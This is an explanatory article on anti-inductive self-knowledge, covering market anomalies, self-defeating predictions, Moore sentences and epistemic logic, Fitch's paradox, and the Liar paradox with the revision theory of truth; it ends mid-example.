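# Anti-inductive self-knowledge: how learning about one's own mind changes what there is to know

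## What it means for self-knowledge to be anti-inductive

Self-knowledge is what a person, or any other thinking system, knows about its own states, habits and future conduct. Learning about something usually doesn't change it. An astronomer who works out the orbit of Mars does not change the orbit. Learning about oneself can be different, because learning changes the learner, who is also the subject being studied. A pattern is *anti-inductive* if it tends to disappear when those who produce it learn of it and act on it. The term is a play on induction, the practice of expecting past regularities to continue. Some of the patterns people discover in themselves are anti-inductive, but many are not. Logicians, computer scientists, decision theorists and psychologists have each studied part of the question of which patterns are.

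### The market pattern behind the word

The term "anti-inductive" comes from writing about finance. Yudkowsky (2009), who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, offered it in *Markets are Anti-Inductive* as a sharper warning than the economists' phrase "efficient market". He argued that an investor who wants more than the going return for a given risk has to know something that other traders don't. Otherwise they buy too, and bid the price up until the extra return is gone.

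Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, put the idea more simply in *The Influenza Of Evil* (2015): "To detect a pattern is to destroy the pattern." Suppose traders learn that shares are always low on Tuesdays. They buy on Tuesdays, the extra demand raises the price, and the dip goes away.

Alexander's Tuesday example is invented, but US share prices did once tend to dip on Mondays. Geoffrey Smith and Russell Robins studied returns from 1926 to 2014. According to ASU News' *ASU research helps debunk myth of stock market 'weekend effect'*, they found an average Monday loss of about 0.18 per cent up to 1974 and about 0.05 per cent from 1975, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. *Rise and Fall of Calendar Anomalies over a Century* (Plastun, Sibande and colleagues, 2019) followed the Dow Jones index from 1900 to 2018. Bloomberg reports that the study found Mondays did reliably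 worse than other days for six decades ending in the 1980s, but not afterwards.

The standard example simplifies the record. It is less clear whether traders eliminated the dip, which had already gone by the time the major studies confirming it appeared. Smith declined to guess at a cause in Fronteras Desk's *ASU Professor Debunks Stock-Market Myth*. But the pattern had received some earlier notice. Niederhoffer (2015), in *The Friday Monday Effect*, recalls writing with Frank Cross in 1970 about falling Fridays followed by falling Mondays, in work published in 1973. Another Monday pattern has persisted since its discovery. US researchers noticed in 1993 that the market tends to reverse Monday's move over the rest of the week, and University of Otago's *Monday returns* describes a 2015 study that still found the reversal and suggested it might be profitable to trade on.

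Writers have since extended the term in several ways. In *Conversation Deliberately Skirts The Border Of Incomprehensibility* (2017), Alexander applied it to conversation. A polite hint works only while the listener could plausibly have missed it, so once everyone understands a hint, speakers need a vaguer one. Jarvis (2021), in *Anti-Inductivity with Suspended Reason, Quinn Lewandowski and Crispy Chicken*, recorded a group of pseudonymous bloggers who had used the term among themselves for six months before noticing that they meant different things by it. One called a game anti-inductive if a good move leaked information that other players could use. Another also included visible prizes that the first comer takes, such as a $20 bill on the floor of Grand Central. A friend of theirs apparently meant any game without a final winning move, which rules out tic-tac-toe. *What if human reasoning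 is anti-inductive?* uses the word for a style of inference in which seeing more of a thing leads one to expect less of it. That is a theory of how people reason rather than of how their conclusions affect the facts.

### From a market to one mind

None of these writers was mainly describing a mind that studies itself, so applying the word to one extends their usage. In a market, a trader who spots the Monday dip is separate from the crowd that produces it, and can keep quiet, trade small and watch the pattern last for years. The dip disappears only as word spreads and rivals compete for the profit. Someone who spots a regularity in their own behaviour can't keep it secret from the person producing it, because they are that person. They also have no rivals whose competition would remove the habit, so it will usually stay unless they have some motive to change, such as a wish to be different,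 embarrassment or boredom with the habit.

Discovering something about one's own mind is also an event in that mind. A mind that predicts its own behavior is an *embedded predictor*, meaning that it is part of the system it predicts. To be accurate, it must account for the effects of its own prediction. This may be possible. When one reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that exploiting a market prediction invalidates it, another reader, wedrifid, replied, "You can predict your own exploitation."

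A woman looks back over several years of dealing with persistent relatives and concludes, "I always give in at the third request." This conclusion becomes part of her *self-model*, which is whatever in a mind represents that mind's own states, dispositions or future behaviour. Her *credence* is how strongly she expects to give in next time, written as a number from 0 to 1. Her credence may affect what she does. The *response function* b describes this relationship, where b(p) is the actual chance of an act when the agent's credence in that act is p.

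Suppose, for illustration, that for her

b(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p.

While she feels sure of holding out (p = 0) she is off her guard, and gives in nine times out of ten. Then she studies her record and adopts a credence of 0.9. Now she sees the third request coming and rehearses a refusal, and her chance of giving in falls to b(0.9) = 0.18. The forecast "I will give in" has become a *self-defeating prediction*, one that is false because someone believes or announces it. (Strictly, it is false on most occasions, and the credence of 0.9 is badly off rather than false.)

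Her prediction is correct only when p = 0.9 − 0.8p, which gives p = 0.5. A prediction that is still correct after the agent believes it, so that b(p) = p, is called a *fixed point*. This example leaves open whether every response function has a fixed point, and whether a mind that starts with a different credence would settle at one.

The same discovery can have the opposite effect. Someone else might take "I always give in" as a verdict on his character and stop trying. If he gives in whenever he is certain he will, and holds out whenever he is certain he won't, then b(1) = 1 and b(0) = 0, and each forecast is a *self-fulfilling prediction*, true because he believes it. Blockworks' *Busting the myth of efficient markets* gives a market example, recounting the investor George Soros's view that prices help to create the values they supposedly measure. In the 1960s, investors believed that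 conglomerates could create value by buying smaller companies and bid up their shares, and the higher share prices helped the conglomerates pay for acquisitions. But a fixed point need not be self-fulfilling. If our woman gives in nine times out of ten whatever she expects, then 0.9 is a fixed point that her belief did not bring about.

A failed forecast of this kind is poor evidence that the forecaster knew too little. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, describes a teacher who warns a student that they are likely to fail a test. The student studies harder and passes, and the teacher may lose credibility despite having been right about what would have happened without the warning. The conditional forecast "You will fail if you go on like this" was true throughout. The woman can likewise restate her discovery as "I give in at the third request when I haven't thought about it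 beforehand", which stays true after she learns it. Whether learning a fact about oneself makes it false therefore depends a good deal on how one words the fact.

### Three separate claims

People who say that a mind cannot fully know itself may mean any of three things, and they often run them together.

They may mean that the learnt fact becomes false. "I always give in at the third request" was true up to the evening when the woman noticed it, and became false the following week. She knew something true about her own disposition, at least for a moment. It remains true that she had always given in up to then, but she can no longer use that fact to predict what she will do next time.

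Or they may mean that the fact stays true, but learning it creates new facts to know. Suppose she notices the habit and gives in anyway. The habit hasn't changed, but she now gives in knowingly, and her self-model doesn't yet include the fact that she knows about her habit. If she learns that fact too, she creates another. Her self-model might then be right on every point but never complete. It isn't obvious that this series must go on forever, since a library catalogue can include an entry for itself, and a mind might be able to do something similar.

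The remaining claim is that the mind could never have learnt the fact at all. Imagine a more contrary person, who refuses whenever he firmly expects to give in, and gives in whenever he firmly expects to refuse. His sister knows how he works. If she can see what he expects, she can say correctly what he will do, so long as she keeps it to herself. He cannot hold the same yes-or-no forecast and be right, because holding it would make it wrong. He has lost no knowledge here, since he never had it. (An intermediate credence may still be open to him: if b(p) = 1 − p, then 0.5 is a fixed point.)

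Different arguments bear on different claims. Some announcements are true only until the hearer takes them in, so learning them makes them false. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If a logician adds the consistency statement as an axiom, the enlarged system cannot prove its own consistency either, so a new unknown replaces the old one. Computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot work out, includes proofs that some facts are out of reach from the start. Research on people who change when they learn how others classify them can show a description becoming false or becoming true, but it could hardly show that a fact was unreachable in principle.

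Most proofs of unreachability use a *diagonal construction*, which builds a case that consults a given predictor or theory about itself and then does the opposite of the answer. Suppose an engineer offers a program that supposedly predicts, for any machine, whether it will light its red lamp or its green one. We can build a machine that runs a copy of the program on a full description of the machine itself, then lights whichever lamp the copy did not predict. If the copy never answers, the machine lights nothing, and the program has failed by making no prediction. Cleverer programming doesn't help, because the machine can be built from whatever program the engineer writes. A second program might predict this machine correctly, but a second machine can then be built to defeat that program. The construction therefore shows that every such predictor fails on some machine, but not that any single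 machine defeats every predictor, or that ordinary people go about contradicting forecasts of themselves. The name goes back to Georg Cantor, who showed that any list of endless sequences leaves one out. Changing the first entry of the first sequence, the second entry of the second, and so on down the diagonal gives a sequence that differs from every sequence on the list. The Liar sentence, "this sentence is false", has a similar structure.

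### What learning leaves alone

Much self-knowledge is stable. Someone who learns that their blood type is O negative has the same blood as before, and someone who notices that they remember the capital of Peru still remembers it, perhaps a little better. Both now know one more thing about themselves, so learning has still created a new fact, but a trivial one.

The difference is whether the belief can affect the fact. A reader of Yudkowsky's post, behemoth, illustrated this with a coin of unknown bias that has landed heads nine times in a row. If traders can buy and sell a contract that pays a dollar if the next flip is heads, they will, by the usual calculation, bid its price up to ten elevenths of a dollar, where no expected profit remains. Their beliefs change the price but have no effect on the coin. Some patterns in prices also persist even when everyone knows about them. Another reader,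 dankane, pointed out that two shares of Google stock keep trading at about the same price however many people notice, and argued that an effect disappears only if someone can profit by acting on it.

A reason to change plays the role in a mind that profit plays in a market, but the person also needs to be able to change. A man who learns that he always puts on his left shoe first could easily change the habit but has no reason to. If he learns that he blushes when people praise him, he may have good reason to stop but be unable to, and knowing about it may even make him blush more.

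As a universal law, "patterns vanish when noticed" refutes itself, because it is a pattern that people have noticed and it has not vanished. Alexander ended the 2015 essay with a joking apology for claiming to have found a pattern in an anti-inductive domain. Under Yudkowsky's post, a reader called Eric6 asked whether markets would become inductive once everyone realised that they were anti-inductive. Liron, who replied, took the claim to be about confident forecasts of prices, those that put most of the probability on a few outcomes. Markets act to make such forecasts score badly. This narrower claim survives being noticed because knowing it gives nobody a confident forecast of their own and only makes them think twice before holding one. No trade exploits the general rule, so trading doesn't weaken it.

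With a single mind I think the reply is weaker, because a rule about oneself can be a reason to act.

Someone who has learnt "I drop bad habits as soon as I notice them" may stop making the effort and keep the next bad habit for years. For someone else, the rule may hold for life. The rule has its own response function, which we can find only by watching what the person does.

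## True statements that become false once they are learnt

A woman who learns that she always gives in at the third request can make that false only if she wants to change and is able to. Other truths about a person become false when she learns them, whatever she wants. Suppose it is raining in Lisbon and Ana, who is in Oslo, doesn't know it. A friend tells her, "It's raining in Lisbon and you don't know it." His remark is true when he makes it, but Ana believes him and so now knows that it is raining there, which makes the second half false.

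His remark is a *Moore sentence*, which has the form "p, and you do not know that p", where p can be any statement of fact. It is named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who discussed a first-person version in 1942. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives his example of a man who says he went to the pictures last Tuesday but doesn't believe that he did. This could be true, since people forget things, but nobody can sensibly assert it of himself. A speaker can sensibly assert the second-person version, but it becomes false once the hearer learns that p. *Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic* (Holliday and Icard, 2010) quotes the logician Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 comment that "you may come to know that what I said was true", but that saying it makes it false.

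### Checking the sentence in two worlds

Logicians usually represent what someone knows by listing the possible worlds that her information leaves open. She knows a statement if it is true in all of them. Before the call, Ana's information leaves open a wet world, where p ("it is raining in Lisbon") is true, and a dry world, where p is false. The wet world is the actual one.

In the wet world the friend's remark is true, because it is raining and Ana doesn't know it. She doesn't know it because the dry world is still open. In the dry world the remark is false, because it isn't raining. When Ana learns something from a source she trusts completely, she deletes every world in which it was false, so she deletes the dry world. It is raining in the only world left, so Ana now knows that it is raining, and the second half of the remark is false.

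*Public announcement logic*, which Jan Plaza introduced in 1989, describes the effects of truthful statements that everyone hears and accepts. In its notation, [φ]ψ means that ψ is true after a truthful announcement of φ. A statement is *successful* if [φ]φ holds in every model, so that it always stays true when truthfully announced. It is *self-refuting* if [φ]¬φ holds in every model, so that it always becomes false. Hans van Ditmarsch and Barteld Kooi, who studied these effects in 2006, use the term *unsuccessful update* for a particular occasion when announcing a true statement makes it false.

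Whether a statement becomes false once it is learnt can depend on the circumstances. Holliday and Icard give the example of statements of the form "p, and for all you know, q". Suppose a friend tells Ana, "It's raining in Lisbon, and for all you know the open-air concert is going ahead." If Ana has no idea what the organisers do in bad weather, the remark stays true after she hears it. If she knows that they always cancel the concert when it rains, she learns from the first half that there is no concert, and the second half becomes false.

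### Which statements fail

When an announcement deletes worlds, a true statement about the weather stays true. So does the statement that Ana knows something, because what was true in every open world is still true in the ones that remain. But the statement that Ana does not know p can become false, because it requires at least one open world in which p is false, and the announcement may delete every such world.

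Holliday and Icard proved that, for a single person, every self-refuting statement is a Moore sentence in a slightly extended sense. It can be rewritten as a list of alternatives, each of which combines some facts with a claim of ignorance that would become false if she learnt those facts. They also proved that if she has full *introspection*, meaning that she always knows what she knows and what she doesn't, any statement that even occasionally becomes false when she learns it has at least one alternative that behaves like the concert remark. Some of these statements look nothing like Moore's until they are rewritten this way.

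Real people don't have full introspection, so even a statement only that someone doesn't know something can become false when that person learns it. Suppose Ana always gets a message when her train isn't running, but this morning she hasn't stopped to think about whether she has had one. She therefore leaves open two possibilities: the train is running and she doesn't know whether it is, or it isn't running and she knows that it isn't. The first is actually the case. Her friend says, "You don't know whether your train is running." This rules out the second possibility, so she concludes that the train is running, and now she knows. The case follows the pattern of a two-world example in Holliday and Icard's paper. The friend's remark is not a Moore sentence, because he didn't tell her whether the train was running. A fully introspective Ana would already have known that she didn't know, and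 would have learnt nothing from him.

The Moore sentence also combines two properties that are usually separate. It becomes false when the person it describes is told it, and that person could never have known it while it was true. The woman with the persistent relatives knew for an evening that she always gave in. Ana never knows her friend's remark to be true of the present, even for a moment, because before the call she doesn't know p and afterwards the remark is false. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, proved that for one introspective person whose knowledge is always true, the statements she could not possibly know are exactly those that become false if someone announces them often enough. Holliday and Icard's paper already contained part of this equivalence.

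Less is known about self-refuting statements when several people are involved. *True Lies* (2016) reports that researchers had long searched in vain for a general description of them.

### Three muddy children

A well-known puzzle shows what people can learn from one another's ignorance. Three children have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other two foreheads but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you is muddy," and then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows if their own forehead is muddy. The children answer at the same time and honestly, reason perfectly, and know this about one another. They all say no the first two times and yes the third time.

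Three letters describe each possible world, one for each child, with M for muddy and C for clean. There are eight worlds, from CCC to MMM, and the father's statement rules out CCC. The first round of noes rules out MCC, CMC and CCM, because in each of those worlds the muddy child would have seen two clean foreheads and answered yes. The second round rules out MMC, MCM and CMM. In MMC, for instance, the first child would have seen one muddy forehead and one clean one, so only MMC and CMC would have been possible. Since CMC had already been ruled out, he would have known he was muddy and answered yes. Only MMM is left, so all three children now know they are muddy.

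Both times, the children's answers amounted to "none of us knows". This stayed true after the first round of answers but became false immediately after the second, so only the second was an unsuccessful update.

The father's statement gives the children *common knowledge* that someone is muddy, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Each child could already see two muddy foreheads, so they all knew that someone was muddy. But before the father spoke, the first child thought that he might be clean. If he were, the second child might think that she was clean too, and that the third child therefore saw no mud. Without the father's statement, all eight worlds would still be possible and no child would know their own state in any of them, so repeating "none of us knows" would never rule any out.

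van Benthem, in *What One May Come to Know*, cites the puzzle as evidence that announcements of ignorance are often useful, and so deserve study rather than repair. The useful part, for each child, is the ignorance of the other two. Each child knew all along that they themselves didn't know.

### The surprise examination

Teachers can obviously give surprise tests after warning that one is coming, but there is an argument that they can't. Suppose a teacher whose class meets on Monday, Wednesday and Friday announces that there will be one test next week and that the students won't know beforehand which day it is on. A student objects that the test can't be on Friday, because by Thursday evening only Friday would be left and everyone would know. With Friday excluded, it can't be on Wednesday, because by Tuesday evening only Wednesday would be left. That leaves Monday, which is then no surprise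 either, so the student concludes that the teacher can't do what she has announced.

The logician Jelle Gerbrandy treated the teacher's announcement in the same way as the friend's remark to Ana. Suppose the students already know that there will be exactly one test, on Monday, Wednesday or Friday, so three worlds are possible. "The test will be a surprise" is true in the Monday and Wednesday worlds, because on the evening before the test a later day is still possible, but it is false in the Friday world. The announcement therefore rules out Friday, as the student says.

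The student then mistakenly applies the same announcement to the two remaining days. The teacher vouched for it only as things stood before she spoke. If she has planned the test for Wednesday, her announcement was true when she made it but became false when the students accepted it, because with Friday ruled out they will know on Tuesday evening that the test is the next day. If she has planned it for Monday, the announcement is still true. The student could rule out Wednesday only if the teacher repeated the announcement and it was true that time too.

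*The Surprise Examination Paradox in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2010) objects that Gerbrandy's account does not meet Crispin Wright and Aidan Sudbury's 1977 condition that the students should be surprised even after the announcement. The objection seems right in the Wednesday case. Gerbrandy explains where the student's argument breaks down, but his account implies that on Tuesday evening a class that believed the teacher would expect the test on Wednesday, and a real class would not.

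W. V. O. Quine had offered a different diagnosis in 1953, that the announcement could be true but the students didn't know it was. The student's argument assumes that they do know and ends in absurdity, so it refutes that assumption. Without the assumption, they can't rule out any day, and even a Friday test would be unforeseen. But students ordinarily do learn things from what their teacher tells them. If her word is enough for them to know which topics the test will cover, Quine needs to explain why it isn't enough here.

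### Truths that only other people can know

In the philosopher Roy Sorensen's 1988 account, the students at first know that the announcement is true, then lose that knowledge. He uses the idea of a *blindspot*, a consistent statement that a particular person cannot know, or cannot rationally believe, at a particular time. "I am a poet but I do not know it" is a blindspot for the poet, though any of her readers may know it is true of her.

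If Thursday evening comes without a test, the announcement implies "the test is on Friday and you do not know it", which is a Moore sentence addressed to the students. They can no longer know that the announcement is true, although they have forgotten nothing and have no new evidence that the teacher is unreliable. The teacher's colleagues, who have the same information, can still work out that the test will be on Friday. The announcement was the students' only reason to expect a Friday test, so one would surprise them. A Friday test is therefore possible, and the backward argument fails at its first step, which rules out Friday.

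Sorensen and Gerbrandy disagree about Friday largely because they start from different assumptions. If the school timetable guarantees a test, students who have had no test by Thursday evening will know it is on Friday, and Gerbrandy's model applies. If they have only the teacher's word that there will be a test, they have reason to doubt that as well as the rest of the announcement, and Sorensen's account seems closer to what a real class would go through.

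Blindspots put a limit on self-knowledge that has nothing to do with motives or with poor introspection. Evidence that Ana is now mistaken about some particular point may persuade everyone else. It can't persuade her that she is *now* mistaken about it, because once it persuades her she has corrected the mistake. She can still know that she has made mistakes somewhere, as authors do when they apologise in a preface for the errors in their books. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related conclusion about discoveries. Ana can't predict that next year she will first come to believe, correctly, that her brother is honest, because to make that prediction she must believe it already. (Predicting her own choices is a different problem, since it is up to her whether they come true.)

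Ana cannot know "p, and Ana does not know it", but as van Benthem points out, another person may well know it. It can never become common knowledge in a group that includes Ana.

### Fitch's argument

Some philosophers have held that every truth is knowable in principle. In 1963, Frederic Fitch published an argument that this modest view implies an absurd one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), Fitch got the argument in 1945 from an anonymous referee, whom later archival work identified as the logician Alonzo Church.

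Let Kp mean that someone, at some time, knows p. Suppose that every truth is knowable, and that p is a truth that nobody ever knows. Then "p, and nobody ever knows p" is also true, so it must be knowable, and K(p ∧ ¬Kp) must be possible. Whoever knows two things together knows each of them, so K(p ∧ ¬Kp) implies both Kp and K¬Kp. Whatever anyone knows is true, so K¬Kp implies ¬Kp. But Kp and ¬Kp cannot both be true, so K(p ∧ ¬Kp) is impossible. Therefore, if every truth is knowable, every truth is known by someone at some time.

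The argument also applies to one mind. Suppose Kp means "Ana knows p at some time". If p is a truth that Ana never learns, then there is another truth that she *could* not learn, namely that p is true and she never learns it. The argument requires only that Ana is not omniscient, and it doesn't use a self-referring sentence, as the Knower paradox does ("no one knows this very sentence").

Philosophers disagree about whether the proof contains a mistake. Timothy Williamson thinks the result is merely an "embarrassment" to theories that overlooked a simple counterexample. Intuitionists, who do not accept that "it is not the case that p is unknown" amounts to "p is known", can block the last step. They must still accept that if nobody ever knows p, then p is false. That is hard to believe when p is, for example, a statement about how many leaves were on a certain tree on a day when nobody counted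 them.

Another reply restricts the principle to truths that someone could consistently know, which excludes Moore sentences. van Benthem showed that this restriction is too weak if "knowable" means that a person can learn the truth from her current position. Take the statement "either p is true and Ana doesn't know it, or she knows that p is false". It passes the test, since she would know it if she knew that p was false. But suppose that it is raining and she is in her original two-world position. The statement is true, but nothing her friend could truthfully tell her would let her know it. Either she would still consider both worlds possible, and so couldn't be sure of the statement, or she would consider only the wet one possible, and the statement is false there. *The Knowability Paradox and Unsuccessful Updates* (2020) traces Fitch's result to the same cause, statements that become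 false when they are announced, and proposes a restriction on that basis.

The loss may be small for Ana. The truth she can't learn depends on her not knowing that it is raining, and Fitch's argument doesn't prevent her from learning about the rain.

### Putting a date on the sentence

After the call, Ana can truthfully say, "At noon it was raining in Lisbon and I didn't know it." She knows this, and nothing she learns later will make it false. After any truthful announcement, the hearer rules out every world in which the statement was false beforehand, so she always knows that it *was* true, as Hintikka's comment allowed.

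Ana's learning did not destroy or alter any fact about noon. The friend's words expressed one fact at noon and would express a different claim a minute later, just as "it is noon" does. But the friend's present-tense sentence became false because Ana heard it, whereas "it is noon" becomes false whether or not anyone is listening. Ana also needs the present tense to decide what to do. If she wonders whether to look up the weather, what matters is whether she knows it now. A self-model that still listed her as ignorant would be out of date, even if its entry for noon were accurate.

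Adding a date to a statement helps less when the date is in the future. Suppose the friend says at noon, "It's raining in Lisbon, and at one o'clock you won't know that it was raining at noon." If Ana believes the first half and remembers it, she will know at one, so what he said was false from the start. Had he kept quiet, she would have stayed ignorant and the same prediction would have been true. Because the date is fixed, the remark doesn't change from true to false, but it is a self-defeating prediction. If she is going to forget within the hour, the remark may be true, and she may even know it at noon, but she can't know it at one.

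If the friend widens the period to Ana's whole life and says, "It's raining in Lisbon today, and you will never know it," he is using Fitch's sentence with a date included. It may be true if he says it about Ana to somebody else, but she could never know, even later, that it had been true.

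## The Liar paradox and the revision theory of truth

The friend's remark to Ana became false because she heard it, but some sentences seem to change their truth value even when nobody hears them. The best known is the Liar, "This sentence is not true", often credited to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. If the Liar is true, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Anyone who tries to decide whether it is true goes back and forth, much like the contrary man, who does the opposite of whatever he firmly expects. The revision theory of truth, a logical theory, describes this back-and-forth exactly, and part of its description also applies to the contrary man.

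### How the contradiction arises

Let L be the name of the sentence "L is not true". The argument uses one rule, which seems to do little more than explain the word "true": for any sentence S, "S" is true exactly when S. For example, "Snow is white" is true exactly when snow is white.

1. By the rule, "L is not true" is true exactly when L is not true.
2. L is the sentence "L is not true", because that is what we named L.
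3. Putting the name in place of the quoted sentence in step 1, L is true exactly when L is not true.
4. Suppose L is true. By step 3 it is not true, which contradicts the supposition. So L is not true.
5. But if L is not true, then by step 3 it is true. So L is both true and not true.

A sentence can refer to itself without being paradoxical. For example, "This sentence contains four words" is simply false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) gives two paradoxes in which no sentence refers to itself. The first is a postcard with "The sentence on the back is true" on the front and "The sentence on the front is false" on the back, so the two sentences form a loop. The second, Stephen Yablo's paradox of 1985, has no loop. Each person in an endless queue says, "Everybody behind me is saying something untrue." If anyone in the queue were right, everybody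 behind them would be wrong, including the next person. But since everybody behind the next person would also be wrong, the next person would be right. So nobody in the queue can be right. But then everybody behind the person at the front is wrong, which makes the person at the front right.

### Tarski's hierarchy and Kripke's third value

The logician Alfred Tarski concluded that a language cannot contain its own word for "true" if it follows ordinary logic and can refer to its own sentences. On his approach, people discuss the truth of one language's sentences in a second, higher language, and the truth of the second language's sentences in a third. Nobody can then write L, because its word "true" would have to belong to a higher language than L does. This keeps the theory consistent, but, in the words of *Logical Consistency as a Dynamical Invariant* (2025), "at the expense of a universal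 truth predicate". English seems to have such a predicate, since Ana can say "Everything my friend told me was true" without working out which level of language each of his remarks belonged to.

In 1975 Saul Kripke, and also Robert Martin and Peter Woodruff, kept the word "true" in the language and allowed some sentences to be neither true nor false. Kripke's construction can begin with no sentence assigned a value. "Snow is white" gets its value from the colour of snow, then "'Snow is white' is true" gets its value from that sentence, and so on. No step removes a value assigned earlier, so eventually there are no more values to add. The result is a fixed point in much the same sense as for predictions, because applying the procedure again gives the same assignment. L never gets a value, because it would need to have one already.

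Kripke's method has become the standard approach, but it works only for languages that cannot express a strong "not", which makes "not A" true whenever A is either false or neither true nor false. If a language had this "not", a sentence that used it to deny its own truth would be true if it were neither, and the contradiction would return.

### Revising a hypothesis

In 1982, Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta separately published another approach, the revision theory, which Gupta and Nuel Belnap developed at length in a 1993 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth*, the theory aims to model the reasoning about the Liar rather than block it. It has only two truth values and keeps ordinary logic, but gives up the assumption that the meaning of "true", together with the facts, picks out one definite collection of sentences. Orilia and Varzi, in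 *Truth and Circular Definitions*, explain that the word comes with a rule of revision instead of a rule of application. We can use this rule to improve on a guess about which sentences are true, but not to determine which ones are.

The guess is called a *hypothesis*, and it marks every sentence in the language as true or not true. We treat facts that don't involve truth, such as the colour of snow, as given. To revise a hypothesis, we pretend that the word "true" applies to exactly the sentences it marks as true, and work out the value of every sentence on that basis. The answers make up the next hypothesis. In symbols,

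hₙ₊₁(S) = the ordinary truth value of S when "true" means "true according to hₙ".

Repeating this produces a *revision sequence*. The table shows the first stages for L, the truth-teller ("This sentence is true") and two ordinary sentences, with T for true and F for not true.

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L ("L is not true") | F | T | F | T | F |
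| Truth-teller, if we start with F | F | F | F | F | F |
| Truth-teller, if we start with T | T | T | T | T | T |
| "Snow is white" | F | T | T | T | T |
| "'Snow is white' is true" | F | F | T | T | T |

At stage 0 the hypothesis marks L as not true. Under that hypothesis, what L states is the case, so L gets a T at stage 1. Once L is marked true, what it states is no longer the case, so it gets an F at stage 2, and its value keeps alternating for ever. The truth-teller keeps whatever value we guessed, and nothing about the world favours one guess over the other. The first snow sentence is marked true from stage 1 on, whatever we guessed at the start. The second depends on the first, so it is marked true from stage 2 on.

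L is never both true and not true at the same stage. Step 3 of the paradox now describes the move from one hypothesis to the next, so it no longer yields a contradiction. Gupta and Belnap read the truth rule as a circular definition of "true", since some of the sentences it covers contain the word "true". Gupta and Standefer, in *Conditionals in Theories of Truth*, later argued that the rule's two halves, "if A, then 'A' is true" and "if 'A' is true, then A", use different kinds of "if", each with its own logic.

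Circularity doesn't always cause trouble. The encyclopedia gives an example of three sentences that refer to one another, presented here as the statements of three witnesses. Rui says, "What Sara says is true or what Tom says is true." Sara says, "What Rui says is true." Tom says, "What Rui says is not true." Suppose we start by believing only Sara.

| Witness | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
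|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rui | F | T | T | T | T |
| Sara | T | F | T | T | T |
| Tom | F | T | F | F | F |

Any other starting point leads to the same result within three revisions. After one revision, exactly one of Sara and Tom is right, because they contradict each other about Rui. So after two, Rui is right, and after three, Sara is right and Tom is wrong. A sensible listener would reason the same way. On most three-valued theories, none of the three statements gets a value, because Rui's can't be evaluated before Sara's and Tom's, and theirs can't be evaluated before his. The example also shows that Tarski's conclusion was too broad, because a language containing just these statements is consistent even though it has its own word for "true", refers to its own sentences and follows ordinary logic.

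### Stages beyond the finite ones

Suppose an endless list begins with "Snow is white", and every later entry is "The sentence before this one is true". If we start by marking every entry false, the first is marked true after one revision, the first two after two, and so on. A separate sentence, "Every sentence on the list is true", ought to be true. But it stays false after any finite number of revisions, because entries further down the list are still marked false.

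For this reason Gupta and Belnap continue the process past all the finite stages. The next stage is ω, the first infinite ordinal number, followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on, then ω×2 and beyond. A stage such as ω is a *limit stage*, which has no stage immediately before it, so there is no last hypothesis to revise. A sentence that has settled by then keeps its value, so every sentence on the list is true at ω, and the remark is true from ω+1 onwards.

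L hasn't settled by stage ω, and theorists disagree about what to do with it. Gupta and Belnap allow either value. Herzberger marked all unsettled sentences as not true, and Gupta's first version gave them back the value they had at the start. (Herzberger called such processes "semi-inductive", as *A Revision Theoretic Model for NF* notes. That is a mathematical term and has nothing to do with patterns that vanish when people learn of them.)

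A sentence is *stably true* in a sequence if it is true at every stage from some point on. Gupta and Belnap's system S* accepts a sentence only if it is stably true in every revision sequence, whatever the starting hypothesis and whatever values unsettled sentences get at limit stages. Their system S# is more lenient. It lets a sentence change its value after each limit stage, as long as it becomes true again within finitely many revisions and stays true until the next limit. (S* and S# cover circular definitions in general. The versions for truth are T* and T#.)

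The leniency affects which basic principles about truth are valid. Since L and "it is not the case that L" are both unsettled, a sequence may mark both T at ω. The next revision corrects this, but the same clash can arise at any later limit stage. The general principle that a sentence's negation is true exactly when the sentence isn't is therefore not valid in S*, though it is valid in S#, along with similar principles for "and" and "or".

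But this has a drawback for S#. To see it, we can go back to the endless list and replace its first entry with "At least one sentence on this list is not true". If we start with every sentence marked F, they are all true at ω, as before. That makes the first false at ω+1. At ω+2 the first is true again but the second is false, at ω+3 the third is false, and so on down the list. Each sentence is false for one stage and then true again, and the pattern repeats after later limit stages. S* accepts none of these sentences, while S# accepts all of them. S# therefore accepts that at least one sentence on the list is not true, and also accepts of each sentence that it is true.

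Logicians call this *ω-inconsistency*. No finite set of the accepted sentences is contradictory, but the sentences can't all be correct about an ordinary endless list. Orilia and Varzi cite a 1985 theorem of Vann McGee's, which implies that S# can't avoid the problem without giving up some of its attractive features, such as the principle about negation. Gupta and Belnap argue that ω-inconsistency is less serious than it looks. The Friedman–Sheard theory, a well-known set of axioms for truth that is closely related to revision sequences, is also ω-inconsistent, and *Development Processes* (2025) calls this the theory's main philosophical drawback. Capping the number of revisions after a limit stage removes the ω-inconsistency, but the system can then accept a sentence without accepting that the sentence is true.

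### Too many versions and too much complexity

Benedikt Löwe thinks the number of rival systems is itself a reason for concern. In *Revision Forever!*, he asks why revision's answers should depend on such small details if it is fundamental to understanding truth. There are also rules other than Gupta's, Belnap's and Herzberger's. *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* (2021) compares one that leaves unsettled sentences neither true nor false with one that makes them both true and false.

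The choice of limit rule can also make unrelated sentences appear connected. If a sequence gives two unrelated Liars, L and M, the same value at the start and again at every limit stage, then "L is true exactly when M is true" is stably true in that sequence. Aladdin Yaqūb called such results "artifacts" and proposed a stricter limit rule to exclude them, but his rule produces artifacts too. The artifact involving L and M does little harm in S*, because S* also includes sequences in which L and M differ, so the equivalence isn't valid in S*.

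Roy Cook raised a more troublesome case. Löwe discusses a simple version with two sentences:

- At least one of these two sentences is false.
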